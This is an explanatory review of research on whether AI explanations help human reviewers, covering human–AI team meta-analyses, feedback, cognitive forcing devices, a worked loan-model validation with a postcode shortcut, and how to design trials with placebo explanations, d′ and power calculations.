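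Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They compared each combination with whichever did better alone:

$$g=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{together}}-\max(\bar{x}_{\text{human}},\,\bar{x}_{\text{AI}})}{s}$$

Here *s* is again the spread of scores. The average was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so overall people and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. People still did better with the AI than without it, by 0.64.

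The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Combining the two improved performance by 0.46 when people alone outperformed the AI, and reduced it by 0.54 when the AI alone outperformed people. In one set of experiments, people classified 81% of bird photographs correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people an explanation made no significant difference.

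Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar loss of 0.35 in newer experiments with generative AI. People in those experiments gained more from the AI's help when it came with an explanation. The team calls this analysis exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the 2024 average is low because participants rarely had a chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind it gave outcome feedback, which means showing people the right answer, usually after every case. Berger and colleagues split the results by whether people had feedback, using the same comparison with the better of the two alone:

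| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34), from 98 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00), from 272 |
| Results with explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48), from 24 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11), from 148 |

The bottom row suggests that explanations and feedback work well together. This makes sense because someone who sees both can learn which kinds of explanation tend to come with wrong answers. Feedback made no clear difference for people who had no explanations.

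However, the table compares different studies. None of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment, and the 24 results with both feedback and explanations came from only four papers, so anything else those four had in common could explain the gap. In one of the four, by Bansal and colleagues, people and the AI together outperformed either alone. But Fok and Weld (2023) point out in *In Search of Verifiability* that this was also true when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

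*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested feedback more directly. Students talked to an assistant that was helpful, unhelpful or mixed. When they got feedback after each conversation, reliance diverged between the groups. In a second experiment with the same materials but no feedback, reliance did not change systematically in any group, even the one with the unhelpful assistant. This is good evidence that repeated use alone teaches people little about an assistant's quality, although the two experiments ran separately, with different students.

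*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) varied both outcome feedback and whether people could see how a model worked. In two experiments, feedback had the larger and more reliable effect on how far people moved their predictions towards the model's. Seeing how the model worked had a modest effect that depended on how the researchers measured it. But moving towards the model helps only when the model is closer to the truth, so these results do not confirm that feedback makes people better at using explanations.

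A lender will find it hard to give reviewers useful feedback. A loan can take years to go bad, and nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Luck also affects whether a loan is repaid. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications with the same prediction, one of which ends in default. Praising a reviewer for one decision and criticising them for the other would teach them nothing. The lender could use old loans with known outcomes and give feedback on groups of similar cases. Feedback is much easier to give on questions about the model itself, because the reviewer can run the model and see the answer immediately.

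### Reducing the work of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people skip explanations when checking them takes too much effort for the likely benefit. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and the path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

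In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path had no clear effect on overreliance. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance because following the path takes far less work than solving the maze. The same path written out as directions ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the software coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. Paying a bonus of 50 cents for each correct maze, instead of one cent, also reduced overreliance.

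The mazes suited this theory unusually well because each had one right answer, the explanations were always accurate, and wrong paths were easy to spot. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that SHAP values, by contrast, give only a rough idea of what influenced an output and do not necessarily show whether it is right.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* that people can give little attention to real attributions. They analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants made a prediction alone, saw an AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. Three of the four groups also saw how much each feature had contributed to the AI's prediction, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

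In one round, the team hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside an explanation, and 87% of the people shown the explanation missed the instruction. Everyone shown the explanation had already given the same answer as the AI, so they had little reason to read further. Across the study, people spent about 46% less time on their final answer when the AI agreed with their first one. They took about four times as long with a text explanation as with no explanation, and about twice as long with highlighting.

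Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after people saw the AI's answer. This result includes the group that saw no explanations. The AI was right in 73% of cases, so people could have done as well by copying it.

### What an explanation lets a reviewer verify

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a person and an AI outperform either alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. A path drawn through a maze does this, because checking a path is quicker than finding one. So does a sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia when the question is where Einstein was born.

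Fok and Weld's table of earlier work lists 29 results. In five of them, explanations clearly helped people working with the AI, and together they did better than either alone. In all five, the explanation let people check the AI's answer. None of the other 24 gave clear evidence of such a benefit. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, after the results were public.

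A newer experiment fits the argument. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed people an AI's prediction first and the explanation afterwards. When the prediction was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%.

Attributions do badly by this standard. With the all-zeros baseline, a reviewer can check that the refused loan applicant's attributions add up to the score of 50, but this doesn't show whether the refusal was right. An attribution can sometimes reveal an obvious fault, such as a lung cancer model that responds to a mark outside the lung. Even then, the model's answer may be right, as Fok and Weld point out. More often, the model is wrong for a reason that looks sensible, so the attribution doesn't reveal the error.

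None of the 29 results involved counterfactuals. Whether these help a reviewer check an answer depends on the question. A reviewer can enter a favoured postcode, run the loan model again and check whether the refusal becomes an approval, which settles whether the postcode decided this application. But no explanation can verify whether the applicant would have repaid, since repayment depends partly on what happens after the decision. A counterfactual therefore gives a validator direct evidence of what the model does, but gives a loan officer little help in judging whether one refusal was correct.

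This is consistent with Fok and Weld's view, because they limit their argument to single decisions and think explanations may be better suited to audits. Their standard is also demanding, since it requires the human and model together to outperform either alone. An explanation might fail to meet it and still be worth having because it improves on showing only the model's output.

### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

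Doctors and pilots use checklists and planned pauses to interrupt quick judgements. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces cognitive forcing functions, which are similar devices for AI users, to medicine and aviation, and warns that too much interruption can reduce performance.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them. In one, people made a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise it. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. These are the results for picking out the ingredient:

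| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong answers | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Rated complexity, out of 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

The devices reduced overreliance considerably, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people without an AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the devices must also have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The AI was right in three-quarters of cases, and the averages imply that accuracy on those cases fell from about 72% to 67%. A manager should therefore consider such a device where accepting a bad output does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

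Every forcing device came with an explanation, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people read the explanations more carefully or trusted their own judgment more. Spillner and colleagues' participants also decided first, and most still missed the hidden instruction.

The devices also made the system seem more complex to people, although the small drops in trust and liking were not significant. Those who liked or trusted the system most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong, which is another reason not to choose a procedure by asking reviewers which they prefer. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three devices, but a 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to a day of 100 cases, so deciding first seems the better choice. It also leaves a record of when the model changed someone's mind.

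Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the devices mainly help people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, only those people became significantly better at choosing both the right ingredient and the right replacement. For the ingredient alone, the two groups improved by similar amounts, 21 and 17 percentage points, so a manager does not need to reserve the devices for one kind of reviewer.

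A change to the review procedure may not help. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. The changes that researchers tried helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the results for professionals could differ.

### Practice and specific warnings

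Most experiments offer little evidence about training because everyone in them gets the same amount. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave all their participants practice mazes with feedback, since people in the pilot had behaved erratically before they got used to the task, so the effect of the practice is unknown. In three datasets that recorded the order of the decisions, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better AI over time only when they had useful signals to learn from. This suggests choosing practice cases in which the model's mistakes have a recognisable cause.

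*Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, proposes that AI systems should indicate which kinds of case they handle well and which badly. This proposal is untested, but some earlier experiments support it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues nearly removed the disadvantage of seeing a formula by pointing out the unusual apartments. When Adebayo and colleagues tested warnings about shortcuts, a warning helped only alongside scores for the suspect feature. A manager who warns reviewers about a feature should therefore also give them a way to test it.

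### A review session for the loan model

Suppose a bank is deciding whether to use the loan model, and its rules say that postcode must not decide a loan. The reviewer can run the model but has not seen the formula. The manager could organise the session like this:

| Step | What the reviewer does | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Practise | Judges two practice models, then learns which one used postcode | Studies of feedback on single cases; using whole models is a judgement |
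| 2. Read a warning | Learns that postcode is a suspect and how to change it | Experiments with images and apartment prices |
| 3. Decide first | Records a decision and a reason before seeing the model's answer | An experiment, which found less overreliance but no overall gain in accuracy |
| 4. Change and rerun | Changes one answer at a time and notes the new score | Maze experiments for making checks easy; using counterfactuals is a judgement |
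| 5. Check agreements | Repeats step 4 on some cases where the model agreed | An experiment showed that people hurry through these; the remedy is a judgement |
| 6. Test a large sample | Changes only the postcode of many approved applicants | A judgement, based on what would disprove the suspicion |

For step 1, the manager could use a sound practice model and a flawed one. The sound model could score 30 points for a steady job and 30 for low debt, ignore postcode and, like the loan model, approve at 60, so that it approves an applicant with both advantages wherever they live. The flawed model should be a variant of the loan model with different weights, so that reviewers learn how to look for the fault without being shown the answer.

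In step 3, the reviewer considers the applicant with a steady job, low debt and the wrong postcode, and writes "approve". The model's score is 50, which means a refusal. In step 4, three runs show that removing either the job or the low debt lowers the score to 20, while changing the postcode raises it to 80 and reverses the refusal. The manager leaves out the attribution with the all-zeros baseline because it gives postcode a zero, which could lead the reviewer to stop looking.

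The next applicant has every advantage, and the reviewer and the model both approve. A busy reviewer would normally move on, but in step 5 the reviewer still changes the postcode. This lowers the score from 80 to 50 and turns the approval into a refusal. The model's decision matched the reviewer's but depended on the postcode.

For step 6, the reviewer takes 200 approved applicants, gives each a postcode outside the favoured areas and runs the model again. The model refuses all 200. The bank has grounds under its own rules to reject the model, even if all of those applicants would have repaid.

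## Measuring whether a tool improves your own reviewers

A bank can't tell from a session like this one whether the explanations improved its reviewers' work. The published averages come from other people using other displays, and most papers on explanation methods report no test on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128 (0.7%) included a human test. That figure is probably too low, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" but not for "user study". Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and it found user studies in 11%. Röber and colleagues cite a figure of 7% for papers that propose counterfactual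 methods.

Existing tests are often small. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study, and 21 of the purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer. Practitioners seldom run their own tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 people about a recent project. Four had run a user study, and 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

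### The judgement, the cases and the reviewers

A trial should measure the judgement the organisation wants to improve, such as spotting flawed models, predicting a model's outputs or overruling wrong ones. The team should choose one main outcome before collecting data, and decide how large an improvement would justify the cost of the tool.

Testing whether reviewers can spot flawed models requires some models with known faults, such as the planted shortcuts in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) recommend planting a shortcut that looks natural, because reviewers can spot an odd one in the raw data without any explanation. For example, they removed every negative film review that contained the word "movie", so the word became a sign of a positive review. The resulting model correctly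 classified only 47.5% of the test reviews containing "movie".

Fewer than 3.3% of the reviews contained "movie", and Idahl and colleagues criticise earlier experiments for showing people only the cases that reveal a flaw. A fairer trial would draw cases at random or let reviewers choose their own. The sound and flawed models should also be about equally accurate on held-out data, or reviewers could tell them apart by accuracy alone.

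The participants should be the people who will use the tool, and they should be randomly assigned to see explanations or not. If there are too few reviewers to split into groups, each can judge some models with explanations and others without, in random order. The drawback is that knowledge carries over. Someone who has learned from a heat map that models can rely on hospital tags will look for tags even when judging a model without a map.

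### An AI-only control and a placebo

The AI-only control group should have the same time as the other groups and the same freedom to rerun the model. Otherwise, you could attribute a gain to the explanations when it came from extra time or reruns.

Another group should see a placebo explanation, which looks like the real one but lacks the information that is supposed to help. For an attribution, the team can attach the scores to randomly chosen features. For a counterfactual, it can make a random change to the input and truthfully report the model's new output. A random change still reveals something about the model, so this comparison tests whether searching for a counterfactual helps more than trying random changes. If reviewers with real explanations and reviewers with placebos both outperform the AI-only control by the same amount, the gain probably came from having something extra to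 look at. Placebos can mislead people, so the team should use them only on old cases and tell reviewers about them afterwards.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used placebo explanations in a chess lesson. When participants made a wrong move in a practice puzzle, the program recommended the best one. One group got no explanation, another got a placebo such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got an explanation that named the tactic, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

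Satisfaction did not differ significantly between people shown real explanations, placebo explanations or none, although Shymanski and colleagues had expected either kind of explanation to please people more than none. On later puzzles without help, people who had seen real explanations did significantly better than the placebo group, but not significantly better than those who had seen none. A satisfaction survey alone would not have detected the difference between real and placebo explanations.

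### Satisfaction, trust and easier tasks

Testing reviewers on an easier task than their real job, or asking them which display they like, can mislead you about whether a tool helps them. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested both methods with photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged their fat content. In the stand-in task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer, and in the real task, 102 people gave their own answer, most of them with the AI's help. The explanations were either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

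In the stand-in task, 62% of people preferred the similar meals, but they predicted the AI's answers equally well with either explanation. In the real task, 63% preferred the ingredient list, but when the AI was wrong, people were right only 48% of the time with that list, compared with 63% with similar meals. A team that chose by preference in the real task would therefore have picked the display that was worse for catching errors, and scores from the stand-in task would have shown no difference between the two.

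This is probably because people have to study an explanation to predict the AI, but can ignore it when making their own decision. The method of observation can also affect the results. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the stand-in task. It is therefore safer to keep think-aloud sessions separate from the main trial.

Trust and confidence can also rise while decisions get worse. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment based on matching papers with peer reviewers. Most participants who saw highlighting from standard explanation methods thought it helped, but they made significantly worse decisions. Highlighting the passages that two documents had in common worked better, although it did not explain the model.

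### When a wrong answer is an error

If a forecast gives a 40% chance of rain, someone who takes an umbrella has not made a mistake just because the day stays dry. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) applies the same reasoning to experiments with AI. Researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if they gave those people enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best choice. Participants need to know the options, the possible truths, the scoring, and either the probability of each truth in the case at hand or enough background to work it out. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flawed decisions, only ten met this standard in at least one condition.

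In a trial with flawed and sound models, reviewers need to know roughly how common the flawed ones are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If approving a flawed model is ten times as bad as rejecting a sound one, a reviewer should reject any model with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being flawed. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1 in 2. Rejecting a model with a 20% chance of a flaw is therefore correct in the first case and wrong in the second, whether or not the model turns out to be flawed. Reviewers who don't know how bad each mistake is will guess, and differences in their guesses will look like differences in skill.

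Hullman and colleagues also advise basing bonuses on the same scoring as the analysis, and calculating the best score anyone could get from the information shown. If even an ideal reviewer would gain nothing from the explanation, there is no reason to run the trial. A trial that falls short of their standard can still show that one group scored higher than another, but not that reviewers were biased or relied too much on the model.

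### More suspicious or more discerning

Suppose reviewers judge 20 flawed models and 20 sound ones, with these results:

| | Flawed models rejected | Sound models rejected | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 10 | 4 | 65% | 0.84 |
| With explanations | 14 | 8 | 65% | 0.78 |

A team that counted only the flawed models would report that explanations raised detection from 50% to 70%. Accuracy did not change, however, because reviewers also rejected four more sound models. The sensitivity index, d′, separates the ability to tell the two kinds of model apart from a general readiness to reject:

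$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

*H* is the share of flawed models that reviewers reject, and *F* is the share of sound models they reject. The function *z* converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, the centre of the curve, and *z*(0.2) is −0.84.

The idea behind the formula is that a reviewer feels some level of suspicion about every model. These levels form one bell curve for sound models and another of the same width, further to the right, for flawed models. The reviewer rejects any model above some threshold. The value of d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, so moving the threshold does not change it.

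Without explanations, d′ is 0 − (−0.842), or about 0.84. With them, it is 0.524 − (−0.253), or about 0.78. The threshold fell from 0.84 standard deviations above the average sound model to 0.25. The reviewers became more suspicious but no better at telling flawed models from sound ones, and an instruction to reject more models could have had the same effect.

The drop in d′ is far too small to show that explanations made reviewers less discerning, because with 40 judgements in each condition the standard error of the difference is about 0.6. If a reviewer rejects all or none of the models of one kind, d′ becomes infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total.

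Extra suspicion may be worthwhile if flawed models are common or very harmful. But if only 10 models in 100 were flawed, reviewers with these rejection rates would catch two more flawed models but also reject 18 more sound ones.

### How many judgements a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The usual target is 80% power at a 5% significance level, which means a 5% risk of a false positive when there is no effect. To compare two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

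$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent judgements, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Detecting a rise in detection from 50% to 60% takes 385 by this formula and 388 by a common variant, so about 390 per group. Those are judgements of flawed models only, and the sound models come on top.

To detect a difference in average scores of *d* standard deviations, a study needs 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*² people in each group. Haag found an average gain of 0.09 standard deviations from adding explanations to a model's output, which would take about 1,940 people per group to detect.

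Researchers often plan for much larger effects. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) and *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) both assumed a "medium" effect, a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. For the first, that meant 53 people per condition. A comparison of two groups that size would detect an effect of 0.09 only about 7% of the time. Larger effects may be realistic for some outcomes, such as how well people understand an explanation, but a team should have a reason to expect them.

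Repeated judgements by one person count for less than the same number from different people, because someone who is cautious about one model is likely to be cautious about the next. If each reviewer makes *m* judgements, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then *n* judgements are worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 20 reviewers who each judge 20 flawed models provide 400 judgements but only the equivalent of 138. Reaching 390 would take 57 reviewers per group. Giving each reviewer more models helps only up to a point, because at this correlation one person's judgements can never be worth more than ten independent ones.

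Ignoring the correlation between one person's answers can make a result look firmer than it is. In Buçinca and colleagues' real task, people were right 74% of the time with explanations and 68% of the time with only the AI's answer, a statistically significant difference. But the test appears to have treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, and only 19 of those people were in the AI-only group. Even a correlation of 0.05 would have made the difference non-significant. Röber and colleagues avoided the problem by allowing for each participant's average in the analysis.

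Few organisations have 57 validators, let alone 114. A small team can run a joint trial with other firms, or compare each reviewer's performance with and without explanations, which removes much of the variation between people. A team that finds no significant difference should report the smallest effect it could reliably have detected.

A team can cheaply screen explanations with models before testing them on its reviewers. Chen and Talwalkar recommend training a model to predict the right answer from exactly what the reviewer would see, to check whether an explanation contains anything useful for the task. Language models can also stand in for the reviewer. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), the models were right 45.0% of the time without explanations, 47.9% with real ones and 45.8% with placebos, and the differences were not significant. Such screens can help a team choose which explanations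 to test, but they do not show how its reviewers would respond.

### A trial with fraud analysts

Chen and Talwalkar propose defining a concrete use, choosing explanations and baselines to compare, and testing them on that use, ideally with real users. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues did this with Feedzai, a fraud detection company, using transactions from a large online retailer.

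The retailer's model scored each transaction from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approved those below 500 and rejected those above 617. Most of the rest went to human analysts, who could approve, decline or pass a case to a senior colleague. The trial used all three available analysts, who together reviewed 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. They first saw the transaction data alone, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data with the score and an explanation. Of the five conditions with explanations, three used real attributions and two used placebos, one listing random features and the other irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

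The main outcome was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. The team estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 order cost the retailer $300 and declining a genuine one cost $80.

| Shown with the transaction data | Revenue lost | Seconds per case | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
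| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The score made analysts faster, largely because they passed fewer cases to a senior colleague, and the calculation added ten minutes for each case passed on. None of the explanations significantly reduced the revenue lost, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made analysts significantly slower than the score alone. Analysts were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, but their decisions did not improve. They rated the placebos poorly but performed about as well with them as with the real explanations.

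Accuracy would have been a bad main outcome. About 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, so approving everything would have been about 85% accurate, better than any condition in the table. But if all orders had the same value, approving everything would have lost about 13% of the possible revenue, more than any condition did.

The trial provides no evidence that the explanations helped, but it was too small to show that they made no difference. Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent transactions, while detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share caught takes about 390 per condition. The stages also ran in a fixed order, and analysts approved more transactions as the trial went on, which may be why they caught less fraud in the later conditions, including those with placebos. Unlike in their normal work, they got no feedback on their decisions.

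*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier trial with the same analysts that had different results. Half of its transactions were fraudulent, analysts could only approve or decline, and accuracy was one of the main measures. The score lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 51.0%. Adding explanations raised it to between 56.5% and 59.7%, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expected fraud to be rarer may have done worse on this artificial mix. Hullman and colleagues warn about this kind of mismatch, which a team can avoid by using the real mix of cases or telling reviewers what the mix is.

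### What to put in the validation report

A later reader of the validation report should be able to repeat the explanations and see how much the decision depended on them. For the loan model, the entries could look like this:

| What to record | Entry for the loan model |
|---|---|
| The judgement that the explanations supported | Whether postcode decides any loans |
| The model version, method and settings | Shapley values for the score, with all-zeros and all-ones baselines; counterfactuals from all eight possible applicants, with postcode free to change |
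| How the team chose the cases | A random sample of 200 approved applicants |
| Checks on the explanations | Reran the model on every counterfactual and undid each change |
| Suspicions and the direct tests of them | Changed only the postcode: all 200 approvals became refusals |
| Who reviewed the model and what they knew | Two validators, whom the manager had warned about postcode |
| Evidence that the explanations help reviewers | No trial with this team, so the effect is unknown |
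| What would require a new review | Retraining, a new approval threshold or a new explanation tool |

If the team ran a trial, the report should state how many flawed models and how many sound models each group rejected, including the AI-only and placebo groups. It should also give the number of reviewers, the number of judgements per reviewer, the time they took, and the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect. The report should also include suspicions that a direct test ruled out and explanations that the team generated but set aside. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether the team reported everything it found or only the results that supported its decision.
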